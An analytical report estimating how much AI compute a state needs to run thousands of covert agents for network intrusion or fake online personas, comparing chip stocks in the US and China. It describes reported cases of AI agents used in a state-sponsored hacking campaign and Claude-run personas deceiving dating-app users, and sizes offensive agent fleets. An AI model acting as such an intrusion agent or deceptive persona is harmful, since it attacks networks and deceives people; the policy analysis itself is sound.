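# Does compute scarcity limit covert AI agent operations by states?

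## What is a covert agent operation, and what does it run on?

A covert agent operation is the secret or deniable use of many AI agents by a state, or by a group that works for one. The agents might break into computer networks, gather intelligence or write propaganda. States have already begun running such operations. Late in 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets around the world, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

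Like any secret operation, a covert agent operation needs people, targets and a way in. It also needs compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them, to run the models behind the agents. States have very unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its *AI chips* dataset that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Whether a shortage of chips limits the size or quality of a state's operations depends on how its agents use the chips it has.

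### The agent loop

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A person sets the goal. The tools are ordinary programs such as a web browser or a command line, and a language model chooses which to use next. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber security from the Center for a New American Security, defines an agent more broadly, by its degree of autonomy. Willison's definition is more useful here because running the loop is what uses compute.

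*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the task. It converts this text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model reads the tokens and writes new ones, one at a time, producing either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop stops when the model writes an answer with no tool request. Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software describes the same cycle and says a complex task can take dozens of tool calls. Bolin says there could be hundreds.

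Doubling either the number of agents or the time they work doubles the number of tokens they read and write, if they stay equally busy. The model writes nothing while a tool runs or a web page loads, so an agent's hours matter less than its duty cycle, the share of time it spends generating tokens.

The length of the context, the text that the model has before it at each step, matters too. In a running session the context only accumulates. Suppose each step adds *d* tokens. The prompt at step *k* then holds *kd* tokens, and over *n* steps the model receives

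*d* (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *d n* (*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 new tokens a step, a hundred steps add up to about 5 million tokens of reading, of which only 100,000 are new. Providers avoid most of this repetition with prompt caching: the chips keep the intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of the prompt and process only the addition. When the cache works, Bolin notes, the cost of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation and not quadratically. And when the context nears the most that the model can take, the software replaces the older part with a summary.

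A long context still slows the chips after caching, because they must fetch the stored results for all the earlier text each time the model writes a new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, as of the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could together write about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could write 500 million, a fortyfold drop for sixteen times the input. In this estimate the chips process every request's input afresh, so an agent with a good cache would lose some output, but less than this.

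### Training a model and running one

During training, chips process a vast body of text to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Agents use chips for inference, which means running the finished model.

Training an AI model takes far more compute than running it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that frontier AI projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and that a large training run can keep its hardware busy for weeks. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, and Epoch AI calculates that a single rack of 72 chips can serve it to hundreds of users at once.

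A state that cannot train a leading model can still run one that is nearly as capable, because some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models without paying for its training and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

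It also falls outside most of the existing law. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in European, American and British rules and finds that they all apply only to training, not to inference.

### Where the model runs

An agent's loop can run on an ordinary computer. Only the model needs AI chips, and these can be anywhere a network reaches. Codex, for instance, sends its prompts to an address that the user can change. A state can therefore choose among three places to run the model.

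A state can use its own chips, in which case no outside company handles the prompts. Some militaries want this. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examines procurement documents of the Chinese armed forces, including a request for chips to support cyber operations and another for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to go with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. These requests don't establish whether the military got what it wanted.

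A state can rent chips from a cloud company, perhaps one in another country, and load an open-weight model onto them. The company knows that the account exists and how many chips it uses, but may know little about what the chips are doing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the cloud a "largely unregulated channel" to compute for China, while the American debate concentrates on shipments of physical chips.

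A state can also pay for API access, where the provider runs the model on its own machines and charges for the tokens. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) This is the usual way to reach the strongest closed models. The customer needs no AI chips, so a state's own stock does not limit what it can do this way. It is limited instead by its budget and by the provider, which can log the prompts and close the account.

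### Counting chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a processor that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the measure "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper".

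The H100e is an imperfect measure for agents mostly because it leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. When a model reads a prompt, the chips process all the tokens in parallel, and the speed depends on how fast they do arithmetic. When the model writes, it produces tokens one at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the stored context from memory, so the speed depends on bandwidth.

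Counting chips in H100e leaves out differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but different memory, according to IFP, an American policy institute. Each chip counts as one H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the H100, and 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. The H200 therefore moves data 43% faster, and holding the parameters of Kimi K2.6 would take four H200s or seven H100s.

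Forecasters have adjusted for this. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) counts the world's chips in H100e but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents a company could run. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and the links between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Measuring only compute could therefore reverse the ranking of two states with similar chip stocks, but an error of that size hardly matters when one state has a hundred times the chips of another.

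### Two expectations

People who write about AI and security hold two opposing views on how scarce compute affects attackers. One is that a shortage caps attacks, because attacks now scale with compute. Axios wrote in the spring of 2026 that "bad actors can now scale simply with more compute", since the number of skilled people no longer limits them.

The best evidence for it comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which set seven models to attack simulated networks under different token budgets. Each tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised it by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no special skill to get the benefit. In other tests, AISI found that the compute an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. If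 that holds for real intrusions, slow, difficult intrusions also need the most compute.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but not many. This analogy describes a whole AI industry with customers to serve, whereas a government can reserve scarce compute for a single secret operation if it cares enough about it.

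The other expectation is that inference has become so cheap that scarcity hardly matters. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running models on benchmarks and finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about five to ten a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* similarly argues that although users pay for every inference, the cost of reaching a particular capability drops quickly. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports AISI's July 2026 prices for attempts of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. An attempt cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. At the lower price, a thousand attempts would cost $46,000. By that month, five publicly released models, one of them open-weight, had completed an AISI network from start to finish, although the exercise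 begins after the break-in and has no defenders.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because AISI's logarithmic curve supports both. It implies that more compute keeps helping, but that an attacker with a tenth of a rival's tokens is only one tenfold step behind. Prices are falling for a fixed level of performance, but a level that beats this year's defences may not beat next year's. Access to the newest models could become more expensive, since Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold.

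The answer also depends on what scarcity is supposed to limit, which is most obviously the number of agents. A given stock of chips produces a limited number of tokens per second, and each working agent uses some of them.

Scarcity might instead limit the quality of the model, which can matter more than the number of tokens. On AISI's corporate network, with the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with a model from August 2024 to 9.8 with one from February 2026. This was a far larger gain than came from using ten times as many tokens. A state can make up for a weaker model with more inference, but the increase has to be larger than the saving in training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the California research institute MIRI, estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much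 inference compute. MIRI also finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, which AISI did not see in its cyber tests. If MIRI is right about the tasks that matter to a spy agency, weak agents will be unable to complete some of them, however many the agency runs.

A covert operation also needs secrecy. A state that is short of chips can rent them or buy API access, and so run as many agents as it likes on as good a model as it can pay for. But the provider, quite possibly in a rival's jurisdiction, then holds the state's account details and perhaps its prompts, which makes the operation easier to discover.

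## How much compute do thousands of agents use over several weeks?

A state needs to rent chips or buy API access only if it has too few chips of its own for the operation. The number it needs depends more on what the agents do than on how many there are. About 5,000 agents breaking into networks around the clock for four weeks need roughly 230 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, while almost as many agents chatting on dating apps need the equivalent of two older chips.

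Three lines of arithmetic give the number of chips:

- output tokens per second = agents × speed while writing × duty cycle
- chips for writing = output tokens per second ÷ output rate per chip
- chips for reading = new input tokens per second ÷ input rate per chip

New input is the part of each prompt that the cache does not already hold.

The number of agents, their speed and the share of time they are active are assumptions about the operation. The rates per chip must be measured, and they vary enormously with the model, chip and context length.

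### What a chip delivers

In early 2025, DeepSeek released figures for 24 hours of its service. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the service took in 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of them from its cache, and generated 168 billion. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and each H800 counts as one H100e. On average, a server handled 73,700 tokens a second when processing input, including cached tokens, or 14,800 a second when generating output, which is 1,850 per chip.

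Dividing the day's totals by these rates gives 131 servers for writing and 96 for reading, or 227 in total. The day's bill of $87,072, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, also corresponds to 227 servers. DeepSeek presumably took its averages from the same logs, so this match doesn't independently confirm the formula. The calculation shows that reading occupied about two fifths of the chips even in a chat service, where people's messages are short.

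Other engineers soon achieved higher throughput on similar hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test in which each server of eight H100s generated 22,300 tokens a second, about 50% more than DeepSeek's. But the inputs were only about 2,000 tokens long, while the average context length during generation in DeepSeek's service was 4,989 tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

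Agents work with far longer contexts, so these figures overstate how well the chips would perform when running agents. The best measurements for agents come from AgentX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in August 2026. It replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the requests arriving on their original schedule, so the test includes the pauses while tools run (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026).

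The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, describe the workload in more detail. In the median session, vLLM (2026) reports, the agent goes through 43 turns. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the cache can supply more than 96% of the input. vLLM then measured how many sessions a group of chips could carry at once if nine tenths of them were to get at least 50 tokens a second:

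| Open-weight model | Parameters | Chips | Sessions at once | Sessions per chip | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 12 GB300 | 256 | 21 | 58 |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 2 B300 | 24 | 12 | 74 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 GB300 | 48 | 3 | 63 |

Sessions per chip is the most useful number here, because it already includes reading, writing, waiting for tools and losses in the cache.

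The headline figure from these tests is 83,000 tokens a second per chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but almost all of those tokens are cached input. Dividing an operation's output tokens by 83,000 would understate the chips it needs by a factor of about a hundred.

The output alone can be calculated from vLLM's price comparison. The same hour of work on the 12 chips would cost $2,926 at the list prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5: $0.50 per million cached input tokens, $5 per million new input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If the cache supplies 96% of the input, that total implies about 20 million output tokens in the hour, or 460 per chip per second. If the cache supplied 99.2%, which SemiAnalysis gives as the theoretical median, input would account for less of the total, and the output would be about 950 tokens per chip per second.

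Spread over 256 sessions, this comes to between 22 and 45 tokens a second per session, compared with about 58 while an agent is writing. The recorded agents were therefore writing roughly a third to three quarters of the time. The duty cycle of one half assumed for intrusion agents below is within that range.

### What moves the result

Batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once, has the largest effect. For each token, a chip has to fetch only the model's active parameters, which in DeepSeek V4 Pro are 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. With batching, much of this fetching serves all the users together instead of being repeated for each one, but each user waits longer.

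SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Each token therefore took about thirty times as much chip time. In an extreme case, a program called TileRT uses eight chips to give one user 340 tokens a second.

Generating tokens faster for each user reduces a chip's total throughput just as steeply on agent work. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*, with test runs up to October 2026, reports about 65,000 tokens a second per GB200 chip, apparently including cached input, when each user gets 100 tokens a second. At 200 per user, the chip's throughput falls to 3,000. Newer hardware reduces this penalty. NVIDIA reports that its Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens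 a second. But an operation that lasts weeks seldom needs fast agents, so a state that is short of chips can run its agents slowly.

Caching matters almost as much. At the AgentX medians, an agent's step involves 142,000 tokens of input. If the cache supplies 96% of them, the chips have to process only about 5,700. Without a cache, they would have to process 25 times as many.

Caching well takes skill and a lot of memory. Quilici and colleagues found that eight B300s running 384 sessions already held 91% of the input in their own fast memory, which had room for 43 million tokens of stored context. Eight B200s had room for about half as much. Even with only 196 sessions, they held just 73% of the input in fast memory, and the servers had to fetch most of the rest from slower memory.

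Software mistakes can waste far more compute. ATOM, the chipmaker AMD's serving program, reused only 5.6% of earlier text in agent sessions until its engineers changed which parts of the cache it kept, which raised the rate to 96%. In another test, the rate was 29% when 96% was possible, because sessions kept going to chips that did not hold their history. An inexperienced operator could easily need several times as many chips as the benchmarks suggest, although anyone can copy the public benchmark configurations.

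Context length determines how many agents fit in a given cache. The 384 sessions on eight B300s took up about 112,000 tokens each. A second benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, also replays real programming sessions, but its inputs average about 27,000 tokens. At that length, the same memory would hold nearly 1,600 sessions. The chips might become too slow before reaching that number, so shorter contexts increase capacity at most about fourfold. Nobody has published comparable recordings from intrusion agents. Their contexts might be about as long as those in the first benchmark if they read long logs and file listings, or closer to those in the second if they make many brief attempts.

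The choice of model changes the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A GB300 can run 21 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at once, but only 3 of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is less than twice as large, so size explains only part of the difference. The models also handle earlier text differently. For each new token, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only selected parts of the earlier text, while about a quarter of Kimi K3's attention layers process all of it.

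The age of the hardware also matters, and counting in H100e doesn't fully capture the difference. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s can serve DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few users at a competitive cost, but have too little memory to serve many. With Qwen3.5, a smaller Chinese model, a B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100. A B300 also costs about twice as much per hour, so one does the work of about 23 H100s on this model, although it counts as only about 2.5 H100e.

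A chip can also perform better than its H100e rating. The H20 is a weaker processor that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, and the Chinese company Ant Group runs it in large numbers. The H20 has only 15% of the H800's 8-bit speed, but LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens a second from a server of H20s, 39% of what DeepSeek got from a server of H800s with contexts of similar length. The official count therefore understates the capacity of a state with many H20s, at least for generating text.

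### 4,700 personas on a dating app

The largest set of AI personas with published figures belonged to a commercial fraud, not a state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the operation GTG-15001. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and filled them with personas that ran on Claude models. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to handle what Claude could not, such as live video calls.

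Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas over two weeks in April 2026. They talked with at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages. A state that used fake personas to spread propaganda or cultivate informants would generate similar traffic.

The messages come to 36 per persona per day, or just under two a second for the whole network. Anthropic gives no token counts. If the model read 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation for each message and wrote 200, the network read about 5,900 tokens a second and wrote about 390.

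At DeepSeek's 2025 rates, the writing would take a fifth of one H800 and the reading about one and a half H800s, even without a cache. If evening traffic were five times the average, one eight-chip server would be just about enough. If the model reasoned at length and wrote ten times as much per message, the average load would still be under four chips.

In practice, the model's size sets the minimum amount of hardware. The parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up about 800 gigabytes at four bits each, so running it takes at least three or four B300 GPUs, even if the personas write very little.

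The personas needed so few chips because they were almost always idle. Each wrote about 7,200 tokens a day, which takes a model less than two and a half minutes at 50 tokens a second. Each persona was therefore writing about 0.17% of the time, so on average about eight of the 4,700 were writing at any moment.

The tokens would also have been cheap. At Opus 5's list prices, two weeks of this traffic would cost about $47,000 without caching discounts, or $10 per persona. The studio may well have used a cheaper model.

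### 5,000 intrusion agents for four weeks

Breaking into networks keeps an agent much busier than small talk. No such operation with published token counts exists at this scale, so apart from the measured throughput, everything in this case is an assumption:

- 5,000 agents run day and night for 28 days.
- Each writes 50 tokens a second while active, and is active half the time.
- Their contexts and cache rates resemble those of the programming agents in AgentX.
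- They use an open-weight model on chips that the state owns or rents.
- The load is steady, with no chips in reserve for peaks or breakdowns.

Together, the agents write 5,000 × 50 × 0.5 = 125,000 tokens a second, or about 300 billion over 28 days. Each agent writes about 60 million of those, as much as 300 of the dating personas.

At DeepSeek's 2025 rate of 1,850 tokens a second per chip, writing 125,000 tokens a second takes 68 chips. The agents write 444 tokens a step, so together they take about 280 steps a second. Each step adds about 5,700 new tokens to read, or 1.6 million a second in total. DeepSeek's servers read about 4,000 uncached tokens a second per chip, so reading takes 397 chips. The total is 465 H800s, or 465 H100e.

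In this calculation, reading takes almost six times as many chips as writing, whereas in the chat service writing takes more. Without a cache, reading would take nearly 10,000 chips. The medians probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a minority of very long answers pulls the average output well above the median of 444 tokens. DeepSeek's rates come from contexts of 5,000 tokens, and its 2025 model would have written much more slowly with contexts of 142,000.

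The newer measurements avoid both problems because they come from whole agent sessions. At 21 sessions per chip, 5,000 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro need 234 GB300s. Dividing 125,000 output tokens by the estimated 460 per chip gives a similar figure, 272. The GB300 belongs to the same generation as the B200, which Dean rates at 2.5 times the H100's speed. On that basis, 234 GB300s are about 590 H100e.

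Other measurements give a low and a high estimate for 5,000 agents. The eight B300s with 384 sessions ran 48 per chip, so the low estimate is about 104 B300s, probably at less than 50 tokens a second. If the operation needs Kimi K3, which runs at three sessions per chip, the high estimate is 1,667 GB300s.

SemiAnalysis' figures for the GB300's throughput per dollar and per megawatt together imply that each chip draws about 2.1 kilowatts. The firm's AgentX test fleet, which has more than 1,000 chips of various kinds, draws roughly 2 megawatts, which is consistent with that estimate. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a GB300 at $2.31 an hour in July 2026 for a very large owner. Customers pay more to rent one, so the rental costs here assume double that, or $4.62 an hour.

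| 5,000 agents for 28 days | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek V4 Pro, slower | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
| Chips (B300 or GB300) | 104 | 234 | 1,667 |
| H100e | 260 | 590 | 4,200 |
| Power | 0.2 MW | 0.5 MW | 3.5 MW |
| Rent | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $5.2 million |

The central case would occupy less than a quarter of the chips on which SemiAnalysis runs its benchmarks.

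A state with only H100s would be worse off. If the ratio of 23 to one for Qwen3.5 also held for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the central case would take about 5,400 H100s, which would draw 5.4 megawatts at the 1,000 watts that Dean allows for each. Extrapolating from one model to another is shaky, but the result is close to the high case, which comes from a different method. The high case has no good equivalent on H100s because chips of that generation can barely run Kimi K3.

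An operation that isn't urgent can also run on fewer chips. Spreading the same 300 billion tokens over eight weeks halves the number needed.

### Checks against prices and other estimates

The same work costs much more at API prices. vLLM's figure of $2,926 an hour for 256 sessions works out to $11.43 per agent-hour, or $274 per agent per day. Running 5,000 agents for 28 days would therefore cost about $38 million, more than 50 times the central rent estimate. The true price would be higher, because vLLM's figure assumes a perfect cache and leaves out the charge for filling it.

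That work includes about 9 billion tokens per agent, nearly all of them cached input, at an average of $0.82 per million. Crosley reports that an attempt at AISI's simulated networks costs about $85 for 100 million tokens, or $0.85 per million. The two prices are close, even though one comes from programming sessions and the other from simulated attacks.

Most of the gap between chip rent and API prices comes from differences in what the customer is buying. A provider's prices cover training, staff and profit as well as chips. DeepSeek's list prices in 2025 would have brought in about six and a half times its daily chip bill if every user had paid them. The gap also depends on which models are compared. The work costs 15 times as much at Opus 5 prices as it does running Kimi K3 on one's own chips. Quilici and colleagues place Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's largest models. For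 DeepSeek V4 Pro the ratio is 106, mainly because that model is so cheap to run. A state that buys API access may get a better model for its money, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which the company published in November 2026. That would pay for about nine of the intrusion agents around the clock, so the 5,000 agents would cost as much per day as the AI used by 570 such researchers. The $2,400 covers everything one researcher runs, so treating it as the cost of a single agent would overstate the four-week total, at $336 million.

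Dean's forecast of AI populations, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, implies a similar throughput per H100e to the central case, at about 170 tokens a second compared with about 210. It has a leading company running 300,000 copies of its model on 400,000 H100e in early 2027. This is 1.3 H100e per copy, eleven times the central case, but each copy runs continuously at 230 tokens a second, while the intrusion agents average 25.

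The agreement is partly luck, because some of Dean's assumptions offset others. Dean assumed a model with 10 trillion active parameters, about 200 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro uses per token. The effect of that larger model is offset by Dean's assumptions that contexts would be only 20,000 tokens long and that special inference chips would have twice as much memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed.

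Some estimates count human equivalents instead of running copies. They divide the number of tokens that all the chips used to train a company's model could produce by the rate at which a person thinks. The results range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of workers. They are large because they cover a whole frontier cluster, and they vary widely because nobody knows what rate to assume for human thought. At 100 tokens a minute, a plausible pace for an inner monologue, the 5,000 agents produce as much as 75,000 people. At ten words a second, a generous allowance for everything a person reads, writes and thinks, the same agents on the same chips produce as much as 9,400 people.

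Estimates based on human labour give much smaller operations. If an intrusion into a well-defended government network takes 10,000 hours of skilled work, 30 agents, each active half the time, would put in that many hours in 28 days. They would fit on two GB300s. The Russian breach of the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, was a far larger effort. If it took 200 people eight 40-hour weeks, or 64,000 hours in total, matching those hours in 28 days would take about 190 agents on nine GB300s.

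By the same measure, the 5,000 agents supply 1.7 million active hours, enough for 168 of the smaller intrusions. These estimates assume that an agent achieves as much in an hour as a skilled hacker. An agent writes faster than any person, but it may use most of its tokens on dead ends. The number of agents in an operation is therefore a poor guide to what it can achieve. If an agent needed a hundred hours to do what a person does in one, a single intrusion requiring 10,000 hours of human work would keep 3,000 agents busy for all four weeks.

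The estimates differ by orders of magnitude, mostly because they measure different things: chips or list prices, agents or people, one operation or a company's entire capacity. Estimates that can be converted to the same units agree to within a factor of about two.

The number of chips needed grows in proportion to the number of agents, apart from the minimum needed to hold the model. At the average load, 100,000 dating-app personas would need about 35 H100e. The same number of intrusion agents would need about 12,000 H100e in the central case, roughly 0.25% of the stock that Dean's forecast implies for China at the end of 2026. Tasks that use many times more tokens per agent would need proportionally more chips.

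The table gives the central case for intrusion agents over 28 days, with the low and high cases in brackets. The last column shows what the same work would cost at Opus 5 list prices.

| Agents | Output tokens per second | GB300s | H100e | Megawatts | Rent | API price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 47 (21–330) | 120 (50–830) | 0.1 (0.04–0.7) | $0.15 million ($0.06–1 million) | $7.7 million |
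| 10,000 | 250,000 | 470 (210–3,300) | 1,200 (520–8,300) | 1 (0.4–7) | $1.5 million ($0.6–10 million) | $77 million |
| 100,000 | 2.5 million | 4,700 (2,100–33,000) | 12,000 (5,200–83,000) | 10 (4–70) | $15 million ($6–100 million) | $770 million |

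## How much compute do states have, and how much can they spare?

By the central estimate, 10,000 intrusion agents running continuously need about 1,200 H100e, and 100,000 need about 12,000. Even the larger number is less than 1% of the chips in China and a tiny part of the American stock of tens of millions of H100e. A state with only one or two thousand H100e would have almost nothing left for other work while running the smaller operation.

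China publishes a national total for its AI compute but doesn't break it down by chip. Analysts estimate most other figures from sales reports, customs records, indictments and satellite images, and many of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two.

### The world total and the American share

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that all the chips sold by the leading designers amounted to 20 million H100e. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some under construction in July 2026, amount to about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. This implies a world total near 44 million, which is uncertain because the list mixes finished and unfinished sites. A rapid rise is plausible, though, since Nvidia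 alone may ship 23 million H100e this year.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. These records are informative because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. The American share is still growing, and was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch AI study (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Applying 72% to the two world totals gives the United States about 14 million H100e in the earlier count and 32 million in mid-2026.

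Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares are based on who owns the compute, not where it is, so they include data centres that the five companies run abroad.

### China's chips, route by route

ChinaTalk adds up the compute China obtains through different routes and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

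| Route | H100e | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia and AMD sales to China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Shipments by Huawei and nine smaller makers |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known data centres abroad |

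The first three groups are in China and total about 1.8 million H100e. The fourth is chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. This is the least certain part of the count because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up the known projects and applied a multiplier for undiscovered ones.

We know most about China's legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. By number, most of these chips are H20s. China bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If they all generated text at 39% of an H800's speed, as Ant Group's did, they would generate as much text as about 580,000 H800s. They would be much worse than that many H800s at reading long prompts, the task that occupies most of an intrusion agent's chips.

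For Chinese-made chips, the count may instead be too high. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their rated speeds. The count also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

### An estimate from the other direction

A day later, ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, in which a different author bases the estimate on what China's AI industry does with its chips. The result is also 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared results only after finishing.

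The calculation has four steps:

1. Running all of China's AI services, from chatbots to surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so the services need 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, so this adds 128,000 H100e and brings the total to roughly 558,000.
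4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The last step divides the preceding result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. The 20% is a judgement based on conversations and other people's estimates. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

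Some of the article's earlier steps are also rough. It assigns about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users who each use 1,000 tokens a day. Serving those users would take nearly 16,000 H100e at the rate it applies to business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour.

The match with the supply-side count is therefore weak evidence. The two figures also cover different things, because the supply-side total includes a million H100e that Chinese companies rent rather than own. If compared with only the 1.8 million H100e in China, the same workloads would mean that 31% of the chips were in use.

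The analysis's breakdown assigns the equivalent of 45,000 H100 chips to government surveillance, military-adjacent AI and industrial systems combined. The author is less confident in this number than in any other. If it is roughly right, Chinese security agencies already use several times as much compute as 100,000 intrusion agents would need, though mostly for other work.

### Smuggled chips

Much of the newest American hardware reaches China only through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in China.

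Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the flow of smuggled chips at both ends. The first estimate started from indictments and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains. The alleged total is almost 300,000 H100e, mostly from two cases: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (about 111,000). Epoch AI then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

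The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Its median is 700,000. Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities.

The detection rate is the weakest part of these estimates. Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. New cases can also change the estimates substantially. When prosecutors revealed the Supermicro scheme, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

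ChinaTalk's estimate of total smuggled compute is a third lower than Epoch AI's, mostly because they disagree about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation.

Trade statistics support the idea that chips are smuggled into China on a large scale. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million in total, and considers that an undercount (C4ADS 2026).

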